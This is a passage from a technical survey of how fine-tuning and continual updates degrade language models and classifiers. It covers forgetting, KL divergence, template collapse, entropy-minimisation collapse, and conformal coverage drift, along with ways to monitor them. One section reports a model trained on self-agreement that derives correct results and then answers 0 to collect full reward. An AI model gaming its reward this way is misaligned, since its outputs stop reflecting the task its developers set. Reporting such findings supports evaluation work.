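The drop occurred even with experience replay, a method that stores some old examples and mixes them into later training. In a test with 100 kinds of image divided into 20 tasks, final accuracy averaged 32.9% across all tasks. But during later training, accuracy on each earlier task fell to a minimum that averaged 0.5%. Testing every 1,000 steps instead of every step missed the deepest drops and put that average at 3.6%. The drop also occurred with four other methods designed to limit forgetting.

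The kernel formula suggests why replay does not prevent old answers from getting worse at the start of a new task. At that point, the errors on old examples are small and the errors on new ones are large, so the new examples dominate the sum. They change the model's output on every old input whose gradient overlaps with theirs. As the old answers get worse, the errors on the replayed examples grow, and training moves those answers back toward their targets. De Lange and colleagues give a similar explanation, separating the part of the gradient that learns the new task from the part that preserves old ones.

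They also found that the gap widened when tasks were less alike, in an experiment that rotated images of digits by larger and larger angles. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Abbana Bennani and colleagues, 2021) implies more forgetting as tasks align, but it measures alignment by the overlap of gradients, not by how similar the images look, so the two results need not conflict. Forgetting is worst when tasks share weights but need different answers. A large overlap does little harm if both tasks call for the same changes, and tasks with no overlap cannot interfere with each other.

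*On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning* (Chakraborty and Raghavan, 2025) describes the gap as frequently observed. The abrupt kernel changes in Liu and colleagues' experiments occur at the same moment as the gap. How much the gap matters for a deployed model depends on which checkpoints reach users. Cursor tests its coding model before each release, so a drop and recovery within one training cycle would never affect customers. A system that updated its weights continuously while serving answers could give users answers when performance was lowest.

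### Supervised and on-policy updates

How much an update changes behaviour on untrained inputs also depends on where its training answers come from. On-policy reinforcement learning uses answers the current model has just generated. These are already fairly likely, so making them more likely usually takes a smaller change than teaching the model answers from people or another model, as supervised fine-tuning does.

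Suppose a question has two correct answers. A model gives the first 60% of the time, the second 10% of the time and a wrong answer 30% of the time. If training discards the wrong answers and keeps the rest in proportion, the model will give the first correct answer 86% of the time and the second 14%. If the model is instead trained on a supervised dataset that contains only the second answer, it will learn to give that answer every time. Either way the model is now always right, but the supervised training changes its behaviour much more.

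Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of this change. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under one distribution to its probability under another, with answers drawn from the first. Comparing the new distribution with the old gives log(1/0.7) = 0.36 for the first model and log(1/0.1) = 2.30 for the second. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that discarding wrong answers and scaling up the rest in proportion gives the smallest possible KL divergence for a model that is never wrong. They also show that, under some mathematical conditions, reinforcement learning with a right/wrong reward converges to the closest solution that is never wrong.

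The researchers compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a language model with 3 billion weights, trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use. For each comparison, they did dozens of fine-tuning runs with different settings and tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

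Of the measurements tested, the KL divergence between the old and new models on prompts from the new task best predicted forgetting across training methods. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. Changes in internal activations explained 52% to 55%, as one might expect if much of the internal change is harmless drift. Changes in the weights explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

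Shenfeld and colleagues also used the small experiment to test the cause. They worked out which correct labels would change the model's answers least and used them for supervised fine-tuning. This model forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment on science questions, removing the penalty for wrong answers from reinforcement learning made little difference. Both results suggest that reinforcement learning's advantage comes from staying close to the model's existing answers. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), a theoretical study of a linear classifier, adds that even entirely correct labels can disturb earlier predictions if they also teach the model to prefer one style of correct answer.

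But reinforcement learning does not prevent forgetting over a longer sequence of tasks. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models on five tasks in turn. The table gives results for the 4-billion-weight version. GRPO and GSPO are reinforcement learning methods.

| Training method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy after all five tasks | Fall, in points |
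| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |

Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the forgetting was substantial. Luo and colleagues chose recent tasks on which the original model did badly, so it had more to learn and therefore forgot more. They argue that earlier studies understated forgetting by using older tasks the models had probably seen before.

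Scores also changed unevenly across tasks. On 11 benchmarks outside the training sequence, the GRPO model's average fell from 59.5% to 53.1%. But its score rose by 8 points on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning with images, and fell by 21 points on RealworldQA, which asks about everyday scenes.

Luo and colleagues object that KL divergence on new-task prompts reliably reveals changes on old-task prompts only when the two kinds of prompt are similar enough. They found that penalising this divergence during training slowed learning without consistently reducing forgetting. In one small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a supervised model and a model that learned from a teacher's feedback on its own answers drifted almost equally by a different measure (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the first retained 83% of its earlier performance and the second 95%. Some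 later work, such as *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), still assumes that KL divergence and forgetting are linked, so its conclusions about forgetting depend on whether the link holds.

A tester with a fixed probe set can measure KL divergence on the old prompts instead of relying on new-task prompts. *TMS* (2026) proves that, for scores between 0 and 1, the average score on a prompt can change by at most √(2 × KL), where KL is the divergence of the new model from the old on that prompt. A divergence of 0.02 therefore limits that change to 20 percentage points. A large divergence does not show that the score changed, because the model may only have reworded its answers.

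## When answers stop depending on the question

An update can make a model's answers depend less on the question or, in the extreme case, not at all. Behaviour scores may not reveal this. If a model answers every question correctly, all its scores are 1 and the between-input spread is zero. The spread is also zero if the model gives every question the same wrong answer. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to compare the answers themselves. Variance isn't defined for answers in words, but entropy can measure how varied they are.

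### Entropy and mutual information

If p(z) is the share of answers that are z, the entropy of the answers is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

It is zero when the model always gives the same answer, and 2 bits when it gives four different answers equally often. Entropy splits into two parts, much as the law of total variance splits the variance of scores:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

The conditional entropy H(Z|X) is the average entropy of repeated answers to the same input X and corresponds to the within-input spread. The mutual information I(X;Z) is how much an answer reveals, on average, about which input produced it. It corresponds to the between-input spread and measures how much the answers depend on the input.

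Suppose a tester asks four questions equally often, and the model always answers them A, B, C and D respectively. The total entropy is 2 bits. Repeated attempts never differ, so the conditional entropy is zero and all 2 bits are input dependence. Anyone who sees an answer knows which question the tester asked. After some updates, the model instead picks one of the four answers at random, whatever the question. The total is still 2 bits, because the four answers are equally common, but input dependence is now zero. A chart of how often the model gives each answer would look the same before and after.

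If the model ignores the question only half the time, it gives the usual answer on 62.5% of attempts and each of the others on 12.5%. The conditional entropy is about 1.55 bits, which leaves 0.45 bits of input dependence, less than a quarter of the original. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *RAGEN-2* that if a share α of a model's answers comes from a source that ignores the question, at most 1 − α of the original mutual information remains.

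Mutual information does not measure whether answers are right. Swapping the fixed answers among the four questions would leave input dependence at 2 bits. The pharmacy's assistant always refused 20 of the 100 questions in January and a different set of 20 in June, and its input dependence was 0.72 bits both times. Detecting which refusals changed still requires measuring the paired change.

### Template collapse

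Wang and colleagues studied input dependence in language models that they trained by reinforcement learning to act as agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. Their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, has 3 billion weights. The tasks included Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, and FrozenLake, in which the player crosses a slippery grid without falling into holes. In this study, X is everything the model has seen so far, and Z is the reasoning it writes before acting. Each training run used one task and lasted up to 400 updates, so the results do not cover deployed models or models that learned several tasks in sequence.

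Developers often track the entropy of reasoning during such training, on the assumption that varied reasoning is healthy. In these runs, conditional entropy stayed high while the reasoning became less and less specific to the problem. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse. They distinguish four regimes:

| | High input dependence | Low input dependence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **High conditional entropy** | Diverse reasoning: varied, and fitted to the problem | Template collapse: varied, but equally suited to any problem |
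| **Low conditional entropy** | Compressed reasoning: nearly fixed for each problem, but different between problems | Low-entropy collapse: nearly the same text every time |

A monitor that tracks only conditional entropy cannot distinguish diverse reasoning from template collapse. Checking the output's format doesn't help either, because some runs produced almost perfectly formatted answers that depended little on the input.

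### Estimating input dependence

Calculating the mutual information exactly would require the probability of every possible reasoning text, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by cross-scoring. They take a batch of prompts and several reasoning texts that the model wrote for each. They then place each text after every prompt in the batch and use the model to compute the text's probability given that prompt. A text that depends on its prompt should be most probable after that prompt.

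The simplest estimate of how much the reasoning depends on the prompt is retrieval accuracy, the share of reasoning texts correctly matched to their prompts. With 64 prompts, reasoning unrelated to the prompt would be matched correctly by chance 1/64 of the time, or 1.56%. The main training runs used only eight prompts per update, so chance was 12.5%.

A finer estimate compares the text's log-probability after its own prompt with the log of its average probability across all prompts in the batch. The difference is near zero if the text is about equally probable after every prompt. It cannot exceed log₂ of the number of prompts, because the average includes the text's own prompt. A batch of eight can therefore show at most 3 bits per text, even if the model's reasoning distinguishes hundreds of situations. Wang and colleagues also divide by the text's length and rescale the result to make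 it steadier during training.

A tester with access to the model's token probabilities could apply the same method to a probe set at each checkpoint. Ideally, one fixed model would score all the texts, for the same reason that testers should keep the same judge. Even then, reasoning that copies a name from the prompt but never uses it would be easy to match to that prompt.

### How well it tracks performance

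In the unfiltered training runs, the estimated mutual information fell early, before the success rate declined, while conditional entropy rose sharply. Wang and colleagues therefore describe mutual information as an early warning signal. When they compared runs with different training settings, the best estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the correlations for measures of entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14.

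A correlation of 0.39 is moderate, with the runs' ranking by input dependence accounting for about 15% of the variance in their ranking by success. Because it compares whole runs, it does not show how often a fall in input dependence precedes a fall in success, or by how long. Some runs went strongly against the trend. In one set of experiments on Sokoban, the run with the highest retrieval accuracy (91%) had the lowest peak success rate (16%), and its success fell below 1% at some point. The run with the lowest retrieval accuracy (36%) had the highest peak success rate (45%).

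### Why reasoning becomes a template

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts on which every attempt earns about the same reward. The reinforcement learning update compares each attempt's reward with the average for that prompt. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from. For a prompt x, the part of the gradient that comes from the reward, g_task, satisfies

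‖g_task(x)‖ ≤ C √Var(R|x)

where Var(R|x) is the variance of the reward over attempts at that prompt and C depends on how sensitive the model's outputs are to its weights. Training also includes regularisation terms that do not depend on the reward. One penalises the model for moving away from its starting state, and another, the entropy bonus, encourages varied output. When the reward gives little guidance, these terms make up most of the update, and they act in the same way on every prompt.

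The bonus could make answers depend less on the input. Input dependence equals total entropy minus conditional entropy. The bonus raises conditional entropy directly, so input dependence falls unless total entropy rises by at least as much.

To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues sorted prompts by reward variance. The reward part of the gradient grew with the variance, while the regularisation part stayed flat. They then trained four models on Sokoban, each on a different quarter of the prompts. The model trained on the prompts with the highest reward variance reached a 21.1% success rate and an input-dependence score of 0.95, compared with 11.0% and 0.73 for the model trained on the lowest quarter.

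The evidence that reward variance matters is stronger than the evidence against regularisation. Wang and colleagues themselves prove that a model keeps about the same input dependence if it stays close enough to its starting state. In one comparison, estimates of input dependence fell sharply in an untreated run but stayed stable in runs with entropy or closeness regularisation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that regularisation erases input dependence.

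Their remedy is to skip uninformative prompts. At each update, they rank the prompts by reward variance and train only on the highest-ranked ones that together account for 90% of the batch's total variance. With Qwen2.5-3B and the standard algorithm, peak success rose from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake. Filtering made almost no difference on two mathematical tasks where the model already scored above 92%.

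Across several algorithms, models and types of input, filtering raised peak success in 30 of 40 comparisons and lowered it in eight, by 3 points at most. In a separate FrozenLake experiment, filtering lowered success by 5 points because all the prompts had similar reward variance, so the filter discarded useful ones along with the rest. Its advantage also disappeared when the game's outcomes were mostly random, because luck then produced much of the variance in reward. Filtering probably has another drawback in continual learning. If the model gives the same wrong answer on every attempt, the reward variance is zero and the filter drops the prompt.

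### One answer for every question

A model's reasoning can also stay specific to the question while its final answer does not. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained on science problems without an answer key. The model was rewarded for answers that matched the majority of its own attempts. After 846 training steps, it worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for the maximum speed of a wheel, after deriving the correct formula. Both answers earned the full reward because every attempt agreed. Counting final answers would have exposed this failure, which cross-scoring the reasoning would probably have missed.

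*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) found a similar effect with 64 multiple-choice questions. A small Qwen model, rewarded for agreeing with itself, mostly settled on the same letter for different questions. All the questions shared one low-rank adapter, so training that favoured a letter on one question could also favour it on the others.

Training on majority votes does not always end this way. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that, on problems the model had not trained on, wrong majority answers became correct about three times as often as they would through repeated sampling alone. But the same kind of reward can improve a model at first and later severely degrade it. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of models trained on majority votes fell sharply in every setting tested, while a method that also used rephrased versions of the questions remained stable.

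### Collapse in test-time adaptation

Image classifiers are the clearest examples of models that come to ignore their inputs while learning after deployment. In test-time adaptation, a trained classifier keeps adjusting its weights to the unlabelled images it receives, for instance when a hospital's new scanner produces images unlike those in the training data. Many methods, such as *Tent* (2020), do this by entropy minimisation, which means updating the model to make its predictions more confident.

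Training a model to be confident is useful if it is mostly right, but the loss doesn't depend on the correct class. In terms of the identity, entropy minimisation lowers H(Z|X) but does nothing to keep H(Z) high. If the model predicts "cat" with certainty for every image, both entropies and the mutual information are zero, and the loss is at its minimum. *ZeroSiam* (2025) lists this as one of the shortcuts to low entropy, along with scaling up the model's outputs.

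A small initial bias can be enough to make a model give every input the same answer. Suppose fog makes all the pictures in a batch look alike, so the model gives each one a 60% probability of "cat" and 40% of "dog". Making each prediction more confident pushes them all toward "cat", including those for pictures of dogs. *CAMA* (2026) proves that once every image in a batch has the same top class, lowering the entropy forces up that class's share of the predictions. One lower bound on this share is easy to derive, because a prediction with an entropy of H bits gives its top class a probability of at least 2^(−H). An average entropy of 0.1 bits therefore implies an average probability of at least 93% for the shared class.

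*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), whose tests include medical images, likewise identifies bias before adaptation as the main cause. Collapse is more likely the further the predicted class shares are from the true ones at the start. Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, observed that models often ended up predicting a single class for all images. They reduce the problem by hiding progressively more of each image and requiring the model to stay less certain when more is hidden. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) instead skips images with high-entropy predictions, whose gradients are large and noisy, and adds penalties that keep the model's internal features from collapsing.

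The damage can also depend heavily on the input. In one set of results from *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026), Tent scored 69.8% on brightened images but 1.5% on foggy ones. Another method, EATA, scored 45.6% on the same foggy images, so the fog alone does not explain Tent's low score.

### Detecting collapse without labels

The simplest warning sign is the share of predictions that go to the most common class. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses the concentration of predictions to decide when to restore earlier weights. However, a run of identical predictions may be correct. If a wildlife camera records only deer for a week, a healthy classifier will look collapsed. False alarms did little harm in the paper's experiments, and lowering the threshold to trigger more resets even improved performance. A reset could do more harm to a language model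 that had learned something useful since the last saved state.

*The Batch Size Can Be One* reduces the ambiguity by testing the model on a stored bank with one entry per class. The current model periodically reclassifies the bank, and the monitor records the largest share of entries assigned to a single class. With 1,000 classes, that share is 0.1% for a perfect model and 100% for a fully collapsed one. Like a probe set, the bank keeps the same mix of classes even after a week of deer inputs.

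*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's uncertainty to estimate how often it is wrong as it adapts. Uncertainty alone would be a poor guide to collapse, because a collapsed model can be very confident. The method therefore runs every new version of the model on labelled examples kept from before deployment, to find the level of uncertainty that now separates right answers from wrong ones. If a collapsed model gets most of these examples wrong with high confidence, the uncertainty threshold drops, and the monitor starts to count confident predictions on new images as likely errors too.

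The monitor raises an alarm when a cautious lower estimate of the average error since deployment exceeds the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. Schirmer and colleagues found that it reliably detected excess errors without raising false alarms across a range of datasets and adaptation methods. Its guarantee against false alarms assumes, roughly, that correct answers are not flagged as uncertain much more often on the new data than on the old.

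Averaging errors since deployment also delays the alarm. Suppose a model's error rate has been 20% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 90%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average takes 77 more batches to exceed the limit of 25%, even before any allowance for statistical uncertainty. A monitor that used only recent batches would raise the alarm sooner but would be noisier.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

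An early public dispute about changes in a deployed language model concerned the same distinction between answering a question and repeating a habit. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 500 questions such as whether 17,077 is a prime number. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. OpenAI had not disclosed what had changed between the versions. Chen and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 had stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, since its average answer had shrunk from 821 characters to about four.

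Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They also tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Even when the March version of GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it typically listed the possible divisors and then called the number prime without trying them. They concluded that all four versions were about equally bad at the task and that the results gave no evidence of lost capability.

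Suppose that GPT-4 said "prime" 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% of the time in June, whatever the number. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, its accuracy would be 50% and the between-input spread of its scores would be 0.23 on both dates. But almost every score would have flipped, from right to wrong on the primes and from wrong to right on the composites, and the variance of the paired changes would be 0.91. The mutual information between the number and the answer would be zero both times, so the update would not have made the model better or worse at recognising primes.

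The change could still matter to users. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that software built on one version of a model can break when the model's behaviour shifts, even if its capability remains. For example, Chen and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version put formatting marks around its code.

If every number on a list is prime, a perfect mathematician and a program that always prints "prime" give identical answers, so no statistic calculated from those answers can distinguish them. Measured input dependence, for example, is zero for both. The probe set therefore has to include similar questions with different correct answers. Narayanan and Kapoor chose composites from the same range as the primes and excluded any with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't identify composites by their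 last digit. The pharmacy's testers likewise need to include ordinary questions about medicines, because an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score on dangerous requests alone.

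## When confidence shifts before accuracy does

A multiple-choice test usually records only whether a model's top answer is right. But the model gives every option a probability, and an update can change those probabilities without changing the top answer. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant passes a question to a human pharmacist whenever it is unsure. If an update makes it more confident in its wrong answers, the pharmacist will catch fewer of them, even though the assistant's accuracy has not changed.

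### Calibration and conformal prediction

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The tester groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. If 60 answers have an average confidence of 90% but only 75% are right, and another 40 have an average confidence of 60% but only 55% are right, the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

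Split conformal prediction uses the probabilities of all the options, whereas ECE uses only the confidence in the top answer. It produces a set of answers that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The tester first keeps some questions with known answers, say 199, out of training. Each question gets a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. For a 90% rate, the threshold is the 180th smallest score. For a new question, the answer set contains every option whose own value of 1 − p is no higher than the threshold.

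Coverage is the share of questions whose answer set contains the correct answer. If a new question comes from the same source as the 199 used to set the threshold, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 180/200, or 90%, chance of being within the threshold. This holds however accurate the model is, as long as the same model produced all the scores. After an update, new scores come from the new model but the threshold still comes from the old one, so the guarantee no longer applies.

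Suppose the threshold is 0.75, so the set includes every option with a probability of at least 25%. A customer asks which of three cold remedies is safe to take with a blood-pressure drug, and the correct answer is B.

| | Before the update | After the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of A | 60% | 78% |
| Probability of B (correct) | 30% | 20% |
| Probability of C | 10% | 2% |
| Top answer | A | A |
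| Answer set | A, B | A |

The top answer is wrong both times, so accuracy doesn't change, but the correct answer has dropped out of the set. If the assistant samples its answers, the within-input spread of its right/wrong score on this question also falls, from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to about 0.16.

With three options, the top answer always has a probability of at least a third. At this threshold, the set always includes the top answer, so coverage cannot be lower than accuracy. Suppose the assistant answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the set also contains the correct answer on 30 of the other 40. Coverage is 90%. If an update reduces those 30 to 5, coverage falls to 65% while accuracy stays at 60%, because the entire loss comes from questions the assistant was already getting wrong.

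### Coverage in language models updated in sequence

In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) looked for this effect in language models fine-tuned on one task after another. They trained each of five models (two sizes of Pythia, two of Llama-3, and Mistral 7B) on eight sequences of tasks and averaged the main results over three random seeds. Seven of the sequences consisted of classification or multiple-choice tasks, such as general questions followed by legal or medical ones. After each update, they tested the model using thresholds set for 90% coverage on an earlier state of the model.

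On those seven sequences, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 points and accuracy by 5.4. Shihab and colleagues report an average ratio of 3.4 between the two drops, although dividing these averages gives 3.8. In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B's coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 over five tasks, while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Shihab and colleagues suggest that larger models give more lopsided probabilities, so a small change in the weights can push a correct answer past the threshold without changing which answer the model ranks first.

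They also tested ten versions of standard continual-learning methods on Llama-3 8B, using one mixed sequence of tasks. All ten preserved accuracy much better than they preserved coverage.

| Method | Accuracy loss, in points | Coverage loss, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain fine-tuning | 8.3 | 33.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights | 4.1 | 28.5 |
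| PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task | 3.5 | 30.2 |
| Experience replay with 5% of old examples | 1.7 | 22.8 |

The two losses were still correlated, at about 0.89, across plain fine-tuning and the ten alternatives, so the methods that kept the most accuracy also tended to keep the most coverage.

### Refitting the threshold

Shihab and colleagues propose a fix that does not change the model. The developer keeps 200 labelled examples of each task out of training, rescores them with the model after every update, and sets a new threshold for each task. This reduced the average coverage loss on the seven sequences from 20.6 points to about 1.5.

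Refitting the thresholds separately for each task preserves the most coverage. On the mixed sequence with Llama-3 8B, the old thresholds lost 33.1 points of coverage, while the refitted ones lost 1.8. A single new threshold for all tasks lost 5.6 points because it guarantees 90% coverage only on average across tasks. It could give 98% coverage on questions about cold remedies and 82% on questions about drug doses. A threshold based only on the latest task lost 12.8 points. Using more examples per task also reduced the loss, from 4.8 points with 50 examples to 0.6 with 1,000.

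The examples must also stay independent of the model. If a developer used the same 200 examples to decide which checkpoint to release, the chosen model would tend to do unusually well on them, and the new threshold could be too strict for other questions. Testing after every update is also a problem because the standard guarantee assumes a sample size fixed in advance. *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction* (Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla, 2026) develops answer sets whose expected coverage holds whenever the analyst chooses to look.

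Refitting the thresholds restores coverage for any model, including one that has forgotten everything. A model that guessed at random among four options would reach 90% coverage if its sets contained 3.6 options on average. The success of refitting therefore does not establish Shihab and colleagues' conclusion that the thresholds were out of date and the models had not irreparably lost capability. The size of the sets would help distinguish outdated thresholds from lost capability, but Shihab and colleagues do not report it.

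Set size can vary even when coverage stays the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, fitted thresholds for eight small language models. Qwen2.5-7B had coverage of about 90% on both CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Pro, but its sets averaged 1.4 answers on CommonsenseQA and 6.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question.

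In *A Conformal Predictive Measure for Assessing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pitsiorlas, Jamoussi and Kountouris (2025) used set size to track forgetting. They trained small image classifiers on five classes, then added five more, one at a time. After each addition, they refitted the threshold on examples of the earlier classes and measured the average set size. They compared this with accuracy on those classes using distance correlation, which is 0 for unrelated quantities and 1 for perfectly related ones. The correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.80, depending on the dataset and settings. They took both measurements at the same moment, so the results don't show whether sets grow before accuracy falls.

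### Stable accuracy on tasks the model could not do

Shihab and colleagues illustrate the effect with one run of Pythia-1.4B on six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The largest single drop in coverage was on MNLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After the model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, its coverage on MNLI fell from 0.87 to 0.34, while its accuracy changed by only two points.

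But MNLI has three possible answers, and the model began with an accuracy of 30%, slightly below chance. It had not yet trained on MNLI, so it had little or no skill to forget. A model that guesses at random needs about 2.6 of the three answers in its sets to reach 87% coverage, and only about one to reach 34%. The most likely explanation is that the model was guessing throughout and became more confident in its guesses. That would matter to anyone relying on its confidence, but it would not indicate that the model was about to lose ability.

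The same problem affects two of the other tasks. Both have two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%, and the model began at 39% on QNLI and 49% on RTE. Average accuracy across the six tasks began at 55% and stayed within five points of that, even though the model eventually trained on all of them. The training evidently taught it little, so stable accuracy in this run is weak evidence that the model was retaining skills.

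Coverage did not decline steadily either. Averaged over the six tasks, it started at 90% and was 67%, 87%, 66%, 88%, 90% and 93% after the six updates, so it ended higher than it began. For the same model and sequence, however, Shihab and colleagues report in their main results an average coverage loss of 15 points over three seeds, and they say that results typically vary by only one to three points between seeds. The two results are hard to reconcile unless they are based on different definitions of the loss.

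The paper has other inconsistencies. One table gives an accuracy loss of 1.9 points for threshold refitting, compared with 8.3 for plain fine-tuning, but refitting a threshold cannot change a model's top answers. Another table correctly shows no improvement in accuracy from refitting. The appendix allots 10,000 training examples to each task, including HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. These inconsistencies do not refute the main finding, but they make independent replication more important.

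### Why score drift explains coverage so well

In the Pythia-1.4B experiment, Shihab and colleagues found that changes in the distribution of scores explained 89% of the variance in coverage drift, while changes in accuracy explained 18%.

Some of that 89% is built into the definitions. Write F(q) for the share of questions whose score is at most q. At a threshold q, coverage is exactly F(q). Shihab and colleagues measured score drift by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the old and new F at any value of q. The change in coverage is the gap at one particular value, so it can never exceed that distance:

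|F_new(q) − F_old(q)| ≤ max over t of |F_new(t) − F_old(t)|

If the scores hardly change, coverage cannot change much either. Score drift and coverage change need not match exactly, because the largest gap may lie far from the threshold. But a high correlation between the two is not independent evidence about why fine-tuning changes the scores. Score drift is also no easier to monitor than coverage, because measuring either requires the correct answers.

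The weak link with accuracy is more informative because it shows that the probability of the correct answer often changed a lot without a matching change in how often the model's top answer was correct. However, accuracy started low on several tasks in this experiment, so it had little room to fall.

### Coverage can fall when the model has not changed

Doula and Mühlhäuser provide the clearest evidence that a fall in coverage need not mean a loss of ability. They kept the weights and test questions the same and varied only the model's temperature and numerical precision. On MMLU-Pro, coverage averaged 0.902 with thresholds fitted under the settings in use, but 0.639 with thresholds fitted under the other 11 combinations of settings.

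That fall of 26 points is larger than the average loss in the fine-tuning experiments. Lowering the temperature can produce it by making the model's probabilities more lopsided. In the cold-remedy example, halving the temperature changes the probabilities from 60/30/10 to 78/20/2. An update that made a model generally more confident would have the same effect on coverage, even if the model's ranking of the answers never changed.

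Mismatched thresholds can also raise coverage. On DBpedia-14, a test of sorting texts into categories, they raised the coverage of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.908 to 0.946. A change in the questions can lower coverage even when the model stays the same. *Conformal Uncertainty Indicator for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) notes that coverage drops significantly when a classifier starts to receive a different kind of input. Keeping the settings and the probe set fixed rules out both causes.

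Stable coverage can be misleading too, because coverage is an average. Sharma and Tapadiya (2026), in *Coverage Hides Churn*, studied image classifiers that kept the same weights while their list of possible labels grew. In five settings that kept the old thresholds, coverage of the original labels changed by at most 0.01, yet on 60% to 67% of images, at least one of those labels had entered or left the answer set. Refitting the thresholds did not prevent this, and across 11 settings it changed at least one decision about an original label on 53% to 90% of new images.

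### Earlier and independent evidence

Earlier research had found that models become badly calibrated during continual learning. In *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*, Li, Piccoli and colleagues trained image classifiers on 100 classes, ten at a time. A model trained on all the classes together had an accuracy of 64% and an ECE of 15 points. Sequential training gave 40% and 38 points with experience replay, and 8% and 72 points with plain fine-tuning. An ECE of 72 points at 8% accuracy means the model was extremely overconfident.

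In these results, accuracy and calibration got worse together. But in another experiment, which trained models to predict actions in Atari games, two methods ended with similar accuracies (32% and 29%) and very different calibration errors (13 and 49 points). Li and colleagues measured both at the end of training, so their results cannot show which deteriorated first. They also proposed recalibrating on a mix of new examples and stored examples from earlier tasks, a precursor to refitting a threshold for each task. *DATS* (2025), a later study of calibration in classifiers that keep learning new classes, reports the worst change on any task as well as the average, because recalibration can help most tasks while harming one.

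For language models, the nearest independent evidence comes from Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026). *The Illusion of Certainty* measures the confidence that models state in words after on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher that has extra information, such as a worked solution. The student picks up the teacher's certainty without the information that justified it. In one fine-tuning run on science questions, Qwen3-8B became both more accurate (from 31% to 49%) and more confident (from 90% to 97% on average). Zhang and colleagues also describe "calibration forgetting" in continual learning, but stated confidence is a different measurement from conformal coverage, so this does not replicate the findings of Shihab and colleagues. No independent group appears to have repeated the coverage experiments of Shihab and colleagues.

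Research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget chosen training examples, shows that a model's top answer can also become wrong before the correct label leaves its answer set. In *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the answer set still contained the correct label for an average of 54.6% of the images that a classifier got wrong after unlearning. This also happened to some extent in models retrained from scratch without those images, so a correct label in the set does not prove that the model remembers the example. Shi and colleagues fitted the threshold after unlearning, whereas Shihab and colleagues kept old thresholds.

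There is even less evidence on open-ended answers, because they have no fixed list of options from which to build a set. For programming tasks, Shihab and colleagues instead sampled 32 programs per problem, kept those to which the model assigned the highest probability, and counted a problem as covered if any of the kept programs passed its tests. Coverage for Llama-3 8B fell by 25 points, and refitting reduced the drop to two points. They describe the experiment as exploratory, and the conformal guarantee does not apply to it.

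### Early warning or more sensitive measurement?

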